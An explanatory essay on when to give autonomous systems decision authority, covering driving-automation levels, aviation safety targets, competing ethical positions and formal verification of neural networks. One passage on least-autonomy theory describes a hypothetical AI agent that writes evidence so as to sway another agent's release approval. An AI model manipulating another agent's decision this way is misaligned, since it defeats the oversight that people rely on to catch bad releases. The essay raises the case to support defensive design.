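# When to Give Autonomous Systems Decision Authority: Formal Guarantees for Learned Controllers and Planners

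## What it means to let a machine decide

An autonomous system is a machine that pursues goals in a changing environment without human intervention. Driverless taxis are the best-known example; others work in factories, hospitals and aircraft, or act on people's online accounts. Engineers train much of these machines' behaviour instead of writing it all as rules. In training, a program adjusts itself to fit recorded data or improves by trial and error. This works even where nobody knows how to write the rules, but it makes the machine's behaviour hard to predict. The practical question is when such a machine should have decision authority, the power to choose and carry out an action without a human approving it first, and what evidence could justify granting it.

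### A thermostat, a cockpit adviser and a taxi

A machine can have decision authority without being autonomous. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off without anyone's approval. People accept this because the rule is simple and a mistake usually means a cold room. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) classes thermostats and lifts as automation because they receive simple digital data and pursue very simple goals with fixed control rules. It defines autonomy as the capability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment.

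Something close to the reverse happens with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry to track nearby aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014), a briefing from the European air traffic organisation, lists two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns of an aircraft that may become a threat, and a resolution advisory gives the pilot a change in vertical speed that should avoid a collision. The system is independent of the autopilot, so the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. Under the Aeronautical Information Manual, the US handbook for pilots (AIM (2024)), TCAS does not change the pilot's authority and responsibility for safe flight.

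In practice the pilot is less free than that sounds, and an advisory system with no decision authority can still determine most of what happens. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022), the pilot should respond to a resolution advisory at once and fly as indicated, unless that would endanger the flight or the crew can assure separation some other way. A slow response can cancel the protection. Official guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation adds that a crew that does not respond takes on responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

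A driverless taxi chooses and acts with nobody at the wheel, while a cockpit adviser only makes recommendations to the pilot. Some machines fall between the two and act under supervision, such as a car that steers and brakes while a person watches. The person doesn't approve each action beforehand, but can override the car if they react in time.

### Where the driver stops driving

The usual scale for driving automation in cars has six levels. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines them in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

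| Level | Name | Example | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Automatic emergency braking, blind spot warning | Drive |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control | Drive, and supervise the feature constantly |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together | Drive, and supervise the features constantly |
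| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Traffic jam chauffeur | Drive when the feature requests it |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Local driverless taxi | Nothing, within set conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | As Level 4, but everywhere and in all conditions | Nothing |

Responsibility for driving passes from person to machine between Levels 2 and 3 in SAE International's summary chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). The chart counts the person as driving at Levels 0 to 2, even with their feet off the pedals, but not at Levels 3 to 5, even in the driver's seat. As a quick test, *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, treats anyone who is supposed to pay attention as still driving.

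The levels describe the roles set by a system's design, which people may not follow. SAE International notes that a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The levels also do not determine who is legally liable after a crash.

Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems differ mainly in their fallback. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a Level 3 system that meets trouble hands control back to the driver after some warning, while a Level 4 system has to cope without the driver. Sifakis and Harel call Level 3 very risky. They describe it as human supervision of an autopilot, which doesn't quite match SAE's chart, where the person need not watch until the system asks them to take over. Their worry still applies, because the person needs enough information and time to understand the situation, and someone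 who was not watching starts with less of both.

They also argue that the steps between levels differ in size. A Level 2 system can rely on the driver to catch what it misses, but a Level 3 system can't while it is driving, so adding features to driver assistance does not gradually turn it into autonomy. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is also large, because Level 4 cars operate in a restricted area, which reduces the number of situations they can meet.

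As the human's role shrinks, responsibility moves to the people who built the system. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that software may have some control authority over a flight function but is not accountable, and that its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law puts responsibility elsewhere.

### The work an autonomous agent has to do

Sifakis and Harel divide the work of an autonomous agent into five functions, and a car shows how they fit together.

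Perception turns raw sensor data into recognisable objects with positions and speeds, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. A neural network usually does this. It is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Reflection uses the results to build and update a model of the car and its surroundings. Goal management then selects goals that fit the situation and do not conflict with one another from a stored set. Avoiding a collision is a short-term goal, overtaking a medium-term one and finishing the trip a long-term one. Planning turns the selected goals into commands for the brakes, accelerator and steering wheel. Knowledge management maintains and adds to the store of concepts and methods that the other functions use, such as the top speed of a given type of car.

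The whole cycle repeats, perhaps ten times a second, and a long-term goal can take hundreds of thousands of cycles.

The scheme distinguishes the thermostat from the taxi fairly well, but TCAS fits it less well. TCAS tracks aircraft and works out a manoeuvre, yet it has a single purpose and no conflicting goals to resolve. Real products also do not always have five separable parts. Some developers train one system end to end, from sensor data to driving commands, and Sifakis and Harel know of no rigorous way to validate such a system.

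The fifth function has also changed. In an earlier version, *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019), it was self-adaptation, in which the system adjusts its own goals and planning over time. This matters for approval because the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can examine a fixed system before release and again with each update. For a system that changes in use, they would have to vouch for the learning process itself, which the agency still regards as a research topic.

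A learned controller, or policy, is a program, usually a neural network, trained to turn observations into actions. A planner is the part of a system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The closed loop is the controller together with the physical system it acts on, each affecting the other over time. If a car steers slightly too far left, the view from its camera changes, and the next steering command depends on that new view. Small errors can cancel out or build up, and we can't tell which by examining the controller alone.

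The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system's makers intend it to work. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Specifications are harder to write than they look. Harel and colleagues describe an employer who wants a robot to replace a cleaner. The specification could list where and how to sweep, which kinds of dirt to remove, or how the floor should look afterwards. Each version still has to deal with small objects in the way and things that might break.

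### What a guarantee promises

A guarantee is a claim that a specification holds, and it has four parts: the property, a model of the world, the assumptions and a degree of certainty. The sentence "the car will not hit a stationary obstacle" contains only the property.

A requirement that a car avoid collisions is imprecise. It could mean no contact ever, no contact above walking pace, or no contact in the next five seconds. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies all three. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes invariant goals, which the system must respect at all times, from transient goals, which it reaches and then sets aside. Invariant goals prevent bad outcomes but do not ensure progress, so a useful specification needs both kinds.

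Suppose we model a car as travelling at speed v, taking t seconds to react and then braking with constant deceleration a. It stops within vt + v²/2a. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (roughly a dry road), the stopping distance is about 21 metres. If the car detects obstacles 40 metres away, it can stop before reaching them. On packed snow, where the deceleration might be only 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to about 55 metres, and the same car with the same software hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h. The dry-road proof is still correct, but it assumes a deceleration that the car can't achieve on snow.

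The 40 metres is an assumption, and the whole calculation depends on it. If the perception network misses a grey lorry against a grey sky, the car crashes even though the arithmetic is right. Sifakis and Harel use the term "relative verification" for proofs of this type, in which engineers verify the conventional parts of a system while assuming that the learned parts are correct. They consider this the most that engineers can formally prove about a mixed system. Someone must still define what "correct" means for the learned parts, and Sifakis and Harel expect that definition to be probabilistic.

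That leaves the degree of certainty. "In every case the model allows" is one promise, and "in 999 encounters out of 1,000" is another. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the chance of error as

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x. N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) the right one, and the bracketed term counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. O(x) is the probability that input x turns up in use, which engineers call the operational profile. G is then the chance of failure on a random demand, a standard measure in industrial safety.

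The O(x) term is easy to overlook. Suppose a network misses one obstacle in 100 at night and one in 10,000 by day. A fleet that encounters a tenth of its obstacles at night will miss about 1.1 in 1,000. If the fleet moves to a service where it encounters half of them at night, it will miss about 5 in 1,000 with the same network. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used.

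Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not deliver provable guarantees for learned components, and argue for statistical guarantees. Proofs about neural networks do exist, but Bensalem and colleagues object that the methods limit either the size of the network or the number of inputs that may vary.

### One in a billion

Civil aviation has the best-known number for "safe enough". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen during the entire life of all airplanes of that type. Its probability must be about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less. Milder failures may be more frequent.

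The target of one failure per billion flight hours comes from British regulators' certification of Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and split the allowance equally, which allowed each failure once per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the airplane as a whole, and the FAA denies that it is a goal for accident rates.

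Meeting the number is not enough by itself. As a rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely, so designers use backups. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats them as one failure unless the applicant can show that they are. A second copy of the same neural network would not count as independent, because two identical networks make the same mistake on the same image.

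No test programme could include enough flight hours to confirm such a rate directly, and complex systems have too many states to test them all. The FAA accepts development assurance for these systems, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Engineers derive detailed requirements from general ones, trace each requirement down to the code and check every link. The work is stricter when a failure could have worse consequences.

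Learned components do not fit this scheme. Their behaviour comes from data, so engineers cannot trace a particular weight to a requirement it fulfils. In the words of the FAA roadmap, "those links are broken". Possible failures are also harder to analyse, because engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviours in advance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give an example from testing in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Software testers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and show almost nothing.

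Regulators have responded by starting with limited uses of learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European aviation regulator, EASA, will at first exclude these components from its two most critical assurance levels. In the United States, the FAA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace agreed on how to certify a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. They chose it because it has no decision authority and only advises the pilot, who is always in the loop.

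An autonomous taxi may not need to be as reliable as an airliner. The FAA expects less of small drones than of scheduled passenger flights. Sifakis puts the requirement for critical systems at around one failure per hundred million hours, ten times the rate allowed for airliners, and holds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee even that. Sifakis and Harel, who oppose handing over decisions without rigorous guarantees, doubt that autonomous systems can reach aviation's level of confidence with known methods.

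Making the case for a learned system therefore requires several kinds of evidence. Proofs come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a specification holds or to find a case that violates it. These proofs can cover the network alone or the closed loop. Runtime assurance monitors the system in operation and hands control to a trusted backup when the system nears a limit. Tests and operating hours yield statistical bounds on failure rates. Controlled trials compare machines with people, and people with and without a machine's help. Crash records and accident investigations become available only after the machine has been given authority.

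## Four positions on when a machine should decide

People who agree on the facts about a machine can still disagree about whether to let it decide, because they differ on what the evidence must show. Some writers want rigorous guarantees before anyone hands over a decision. Others would hand it over once the machine does better than the person it replaces. Many philosophers want a human to stay in charge whatever the machine's error rate, and some computer scientists would give a machine only as much authority as its task needs.

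### Guarantees first

Sifakis and Harel hope that society will not "buckle under the pressure of economic interests" and give decision-making power to systems that lack rigorous guarantees in exchange for doubtful performance benefits. They worry that software will replace large numbers of accountable human operators in critical decisions, and that it will predict well without anyone understanding why. They are not worried about machines plotting against people.

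The best argument for this position is that passing a driving test shows less about a machine than about a human. Sifakis would not let an AI system drive even if it passed the test that human learners take. A human demonstrates fairly little during the test, but the examiner can assume that they also have a mental model of the world, an understanding of traffic rules, a sense of what other drivers intend and some capacity for moral judgement when something unforeseen happens. Nobody can assume these of a machine just because it behaved the same way during the test. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that licensing covers the untested skills indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised practice and long experience of how people mature. No comparable experience exists for machines.

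Testers also tend to assume consistency. If a car copes with a tight gap between two lorries, they expect it to cope with a wider one. Sifakis cites simulation experiments in which AI driving agents did not consistently behave this way. For such agents, a pass is evidence about the scenes in the test, but much weaker evidence about similar scenes outside it.

He makes the same argument about medicine. An AI system could probably pass final medical exams as well as students do, but that would not show that it has empathy, judgement or the ability to justify a decision. This example seems weaker than the driving one, since examiners could test some of those things in other ways. His point about accountability is harder to answer, because courts can punish a doctor or driver who breaks the rules, but it makes no sense to jail a machine.

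How strong the guarantee should be depends on the task. Sifakis's earlier lecture, *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, compared a system's trustworthiness with the criticality of its task. SciLogs' blog report of the event, *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics* (2019), describes trustworthiness as the ability to behave as expected despite mishaps, and criticality as the severity of an error's effect on the task. People can trust a simple automated system if its trustworthiness matches the criticality. A thermostat easily meets this condition, but an autonomous system doing complex, critical work must also collaborate well with human operators.

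Neither quantity has a unit, so anyone using the rule has to turn it into something like a maximum failure rate for each severity of harm, as the FAA does for aircraft.

One objection is that nobody can meet the standard. Sifakis and Harel themselves think that only simulation and testing can realistically validate a whole autonomous system. A requirement that no machine can satisfy amounts to a ban, and it leaves decisions to people, who could not satisfy it either.

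Sifakis and Harel reply that engineers should probably limit their ambitions for total autonomy and divide the work between people and machines. They would combine learned perception with decision-making that engineers can analyse, and they want a theory of testing as rigorous as experiments in the physical sciences. Their guarantee for a whole system would therefore be partly empirical. Their approach is reasonable for a factory or a railway, but it doesn't help much with a taxi that has no driver to share the work.

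They would want independent agencies to judge the evidence against transparent criteria, with self-certification only as a stopgap. Accident-free mileage would not be enough. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) had already called statistical claims of growing safety "naive at best" and argued for a formal model of safe driving instead.

### Better than the human it replaces

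Human drivers set a low standard of safety in absolute terms. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and if a machine drives even slightly better than people do, each year of delay in deploying it leads to avoidable deaths.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research institute, built a model to estimate how many. It compares yearly deaths with and without automated cars, using assumptions the user supplies: how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars arrive and how quickly they spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can receive upgrades. Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict the future.

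The researchers ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early launch saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term.

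If D people a year would die in crashes without automated cars, and those cars drive a share s of all miles and are safer by a fraction r, they save roughly D × s × r lives a year. With D at 37,000, cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of miles save 37 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of miles save about 26,600. The small safety advantage at launch therefore saves very few lives directly, and the total depends on how the cars improve and spread afterwards.

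In the early-launch scenario the cars become nearly perfect by 2035, five years before anyone can buy one in the late-launch scenario. The model's users can justify this only by assuming that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. If developers could get the same improvement from simulation and small test fleets, waiting would cost far less. The researchers did find conditions under which the two policies ended with comparable deaths, but thought them implausible. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND states that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work.)

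Koopman and Wagner criticise a different assumption in the RAND analysis, that the safety of the cars at launch is known. In practice, a developer has an estimate with wide error bars. The developer can narrow them only by deploying at scale, but can't justify doing that while the error bars are wide.

They imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data. A type of event that occurs on average once per 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of not appearing in those data. If there are 50 such types, about 18 will be missing, and together the missing ones will occur roughly every 5.4 million miles. If one in ten of these encounters kills someone, events the developer had never seen will cause a death about every 54 million miles, which is already too often to meet a target of one death per 100 million miles.

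Koopman and Wagner would allow a launch without certainty about safety if the expected safety is acceptable and the developer has tested as far as practicable, engineered the system rigorously and built a strong safety culture. The developer must also watch near misses closely after launch, because these are usually much more common than crashes and reveal problems sooner. Koopman and Wagner would not accept a plan to release a poor car and repair it with updates.

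A falling death toll can also hide an unfair change in who dies. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites an argument by Lin that society might reject cars that reduce deaths overall but kill more cyclists. Someone who favours the human benchmark can respond by applying it to each group separately, which is fairer but takes more data. According to the same paper, 99% confidence that a car is safer than a human requires 482 million kilometres of driving without a fatal crash.

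This position therefore requires comparing self-driving cars with human drivers on similar roads, counting injuries as well as deaths. Kalra does not treat the model's result as a policy rule. A backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and Kalra thinks the cars should probably launch when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

### A person must stay in charge

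In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) credits people with exposing the false alarm by checking one warning system against another. A machine with authority to retaliate might have started a war on the first signal.

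The philosophical case for human control is about responsibility as well as error. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally blame people for what they could foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either of them when it does harm.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Neither its programmers nor the commander chose the attack, and the programmers may have warned that such things could happen. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

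One reply is that we can assign responsibility in advance. Sifakis assigns it to the organisations that design, deploy and operate AI systems, and the law already makes manufacturers pay for some defects they did not foresee. This settles who compensates the victims, though Matthias could fairly answer that paying for harm is different from being to blame for it.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a more radical reply in 2016. They argued that the moral question is whether the technology distributes risk fairly. If an engineer builds a bridge to a sensible standard and a freak storm destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, but we don't usually conclude that people should stop building bridges.

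Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. A taxi that slows near a school because its designers care about children would satisfy part of the tracking condition. A safety driver who has both hands on the wheel but doesn't understand the car's limits would not satisfy tracing.

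This helps answer the strongest practical objection, that people supervise machines badly. Experiments on human supervisors offer evidence about how badly. Some decisions also leave no time for a supervisor to act. A car, for example, may have half a second to brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account doesn't require anyone to approve the braking, because people can exercise control earlier, through the car's design and the conditions of its use.

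Allowing human control to take different forms makes the demand for it less definite. A well-run driverless taxi service could pass if control through design is enough, but only slow systems can pass if a person must be able to veto each action. Regulators cannot apply the demand until its proponents say which kind of control they mean. In either case, a low error rate would not be enough evidence. A regulator would also need to know who is responsible, what they understand, what they can see and stop, and how much time they have to act.

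### Only as much authority as the task needs

A capable machine need not have much authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework for software agents, treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. For example, an assistant that could run a company's accounts may only need permission to read invoices. The main attraction of this position is that restricting the assistant limits the damage it can do, even when nobody knows its error rate.

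Computer security has had a version of the idea since the 1970s. Under "least privilege", each user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this is not enough for AI agents, because they can combine permissions. An agent without access to a secret file may be able to approve another agent's access, or influence the agent that approves it.

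Parisel's theory measures how widely an agent's powers are spread. It arranges a company's resources as a tree, with departments as branches and individual files or systems as leaves. The distance between two actions on different resources is

d(a, b) = F · 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch containing both resources, counted from 0 at the root, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1. With F at 1.75, actions in the two departments are about 0.22 apart. Compliance and Legal share only the root, so sensitive actions there are 0.875 apart.

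One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The theory counts this as a link when the distance between their powers reaches a threshold chosen by the company. A system then satisfies least autonomy under three conditions:

- No agent may have powers further apart than a set budget, counting the powers of every agent it can influence.
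- The company must have explicitly authorised every link.
- No agents may be able to combine their powers in ways the company forbids, for example when one agent approves access for another and either can influence the other.

One pair of agents in the example shows why the last condition is needed. The first agent's goal is to get a release approved, and it writes the evidence for the review. The second reads that evidence and can approve the release. Each has a reach of about 0.22, well within the budget of 0.5, so someone checking permissions one agent at a time might pass both. The pair fails because the first agent can manipulate the second's decision through the evidence it writes.

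The theory has large gaps, most of which Parisel acknowledges. The theory assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it, because both concern the same resource. The analysis is static, so it ignores the order and timing of actions. It covers confidentiality and integrity of data but not physical safety, and it depends on the company drawing the tree and choosing the thresholds sensibly. Parisel demonstrates it on an invented company and offers no evidence yet that it reduces harm in a real one.

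Mitchell and colleagues set the limit by type of agent. At the lowest level of their scale, a language model only processes text. At successive levels, it chooses between paths in a program, then which tools to call and how, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build agents that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints.

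Their evidence is a review of product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports, organised under 14 values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. It supports the claim that more autonomy opens more ways to cause harm, but it does not measure how often the harm happens. They also find that some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, can grow with autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit. They argue that humans should also keep some control over general intelligence, which some people want to be fully autonomous for its possible help with problems like climate change and hunger.

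Critics of "full autonomy" define the term in different ways. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defines it as the absence of responsible human oversight, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines it as performing all tasks without oversight or control. A coding agent that writes and runs new code isn't fully autonomous by either definition if it is confined to a test environment and a person reviews its work.

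The hardest case for this position is a task that needs a lot of authority. A driverless taxi is useless unless it controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. Its operator can still limit where, how fast and in what weather it drives, but someone has to judge whether it drives well enough within those limits, and they can't judge that from a map of permissions.

### Two errors per million, or one, or ten

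Suppose people doing some job make two serious errors per million decisions. The best estimate for a machine is one per million, but the upper bound is ten. Over ten million decisions, we would expect 20 errors from the people and 10 from the machine, but the machine might make 100.

| Position | Delegate now? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees first | Only if the task tolerates ten errors per million and the bound is rigorous | A rigorous bound below the task's limit |
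| Better than the human | Yes on the best estimate, no if the upper bound must also beat people | More data from the same conditions |
| A person in charge | Only with effective human control and clear responsibility | A supervisor who can catch errors, or control through design |
| Least authority | In part, starting with decisions that people can reverse | Evidence that the task needs wider powers |

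Supporters of the human benchmark could disagree about this machine. In a simplified case where its true rate is either one or ten errors per million decisions, its expected rate is below two only if the chance of ten is less than one in nine. On this reasoning, someone who gives the higher rate a 5% chance should delegate, and someone who gives it a 20% chance should not. More data could settle the matter. If conditions stayed the same, six errors in six million independent decisions would give the same best estimate of one per million, with a 95% upper bound just under two.

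Someone who wants guarantees first judges the machine against the error rate the job tolerates, not against the human error rate. If the job tolerates only one error per hundred million decisions, the machine fails, but so do people, whose error rate is 200 times too high. The case for keeping people must then rest on accountability or on their ability to handle untested situations.

Adding a supervisor lowers the error rate only if the supervisor is good. In the bad case, the supervisor would have to catch eight of every ten errors, without overriding too many correct decisions, to bring the rate down to the human level.

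Limiting the machine to 100,000 decisions would keep the expected harm to about one error, even in the bad case. But the operator would learn very little, because a machine with the bad error rate would still make all 100,000 without an error about 37% of the time. The operator would therefore need to track near misses as well as errors before allowing it more decisions.

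## Proofs about a neural network on its own

People who want guarantees before delegating decisions to a system ask for proofs because a proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody will ever test. Verifiers can now produce such proofs for many networks. The simplest kind concerns only the network, and its specification relates the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

### What a verifier has to rule out

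A typical network passes its input through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A very common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit outputs its total unchanged if the total is positive and outputs zero if it is negative. Engineers call the unit active in the first case and inactive in the second. If we knew which units were active, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But different inputs activate different units.

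A property of a network consists of an input region and a condition on the output. The most studied example is local robustness, which requires the network to keep the same label for a correctly labeled photograph when every pixel can change by up to some small amount. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) prompted much of this work. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the 2013 paper showed that even the most accurate networks could change their answer when an image was altered in ways people can't see.

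A counterexample is an input in the region for which the network gives an unacceptable output, and anyone can check it by running the network. A verifier often runs out of time before it finds a counterexample or a proof.

There is a mathematical reason for the timeouts. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a solution is easy to check, but that finding one is as hard as any problem with easily checked solutions. Their argument turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. One ReLU is enough to represent a clause:

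clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

Here a, b and c are each 1 if that part of the clause is true and 0 if false, and "not C" is entered as 1 − C. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds the results for its n clauses, and the sum reaches n only if every clause is true. A few extra units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

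This is a worst-case result, and a particular useful network may be much easier to verify. It does rule out relying on the obvious method of trying every combination of active and inactive units. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### A small proof in full

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between −1 and 1

and try to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. With one input we could just draw the graph. It stays at 0 until x = 0, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the claim is true. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so verifiers work with bounds.

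Interval arithmetic tracks a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Similarly, 2x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], so ReLU(2x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. This gives an upper bound on y of 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct but too weak to prove the claim. No single x reaches this bound, because ReLU(x) = 1 requires x = 1, while ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 requires x to be at most 0.5.

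Linear bounds do better because they keep x in the formula. If the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end values:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

It also never falls below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. In our example the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2. We subtract ReLU(2x − 1), so for that one we need the lower line, α(2x − 1). Together they give

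y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)x

Every allowed slope gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than with intervals, and with α = 1 it is 3. At α = 0.25 the x term vanishes and y ≤ 0.75, the best bound this method can give. A large network has many such slopes. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts them together by gradient ascent, a method closely related to the one used to train networks, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

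We still haven't reached 0.6. The remaining slack comes from the upper line, which is at 0.75 when x = 0.5, while ReLU(x) is 0.5.

Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. Split at x = 0, where ReLU(x) switches from inactive to active:

- For x from −1 to 0, both ReLUs are inactive, so y = 0.
- For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x. Then y ≤ x − α(2x − 1) = α + (1 − 2α)x, and α = 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5.

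Both results are below 0.6, which completes the proof. If one part had failed, the verifier would have split it again. If we had asked for y ≤ 0.4 instead, no amount of splitting would have produced a proof, because x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

Better bounds mean fewer splits. A verifier that used only intervals and kept halving the failed parts would need six pieces for this proof instead of two. The difference matters far more in larger problems. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually split on a unit, into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive. Our split at x = 0 happened to divide both the input range and a unit's active and inactive cases.

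### Forty-five networks that advise aircraft

The field's oldest shared test problem is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, but it advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to replace it, using less than 3 megabytes in total.

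Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

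Engineers had tested an earlier collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests don't show how a network behaves between the tested points, so Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to verify that behavior. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations as it goes. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after correcting that unit five times. Often, after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the remaining units' values determined which case applied to each.

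Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a test with a four-hour limit per query, while the best general-purpose solver solved three. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the aircraft networks. For example, they proved in about eight hours of computing that 42 networks would never report "clear of conflict" in a defined set of encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Checking a property about distant, slow intruders took about 110 hours for 41 networks and timed out on the other four.

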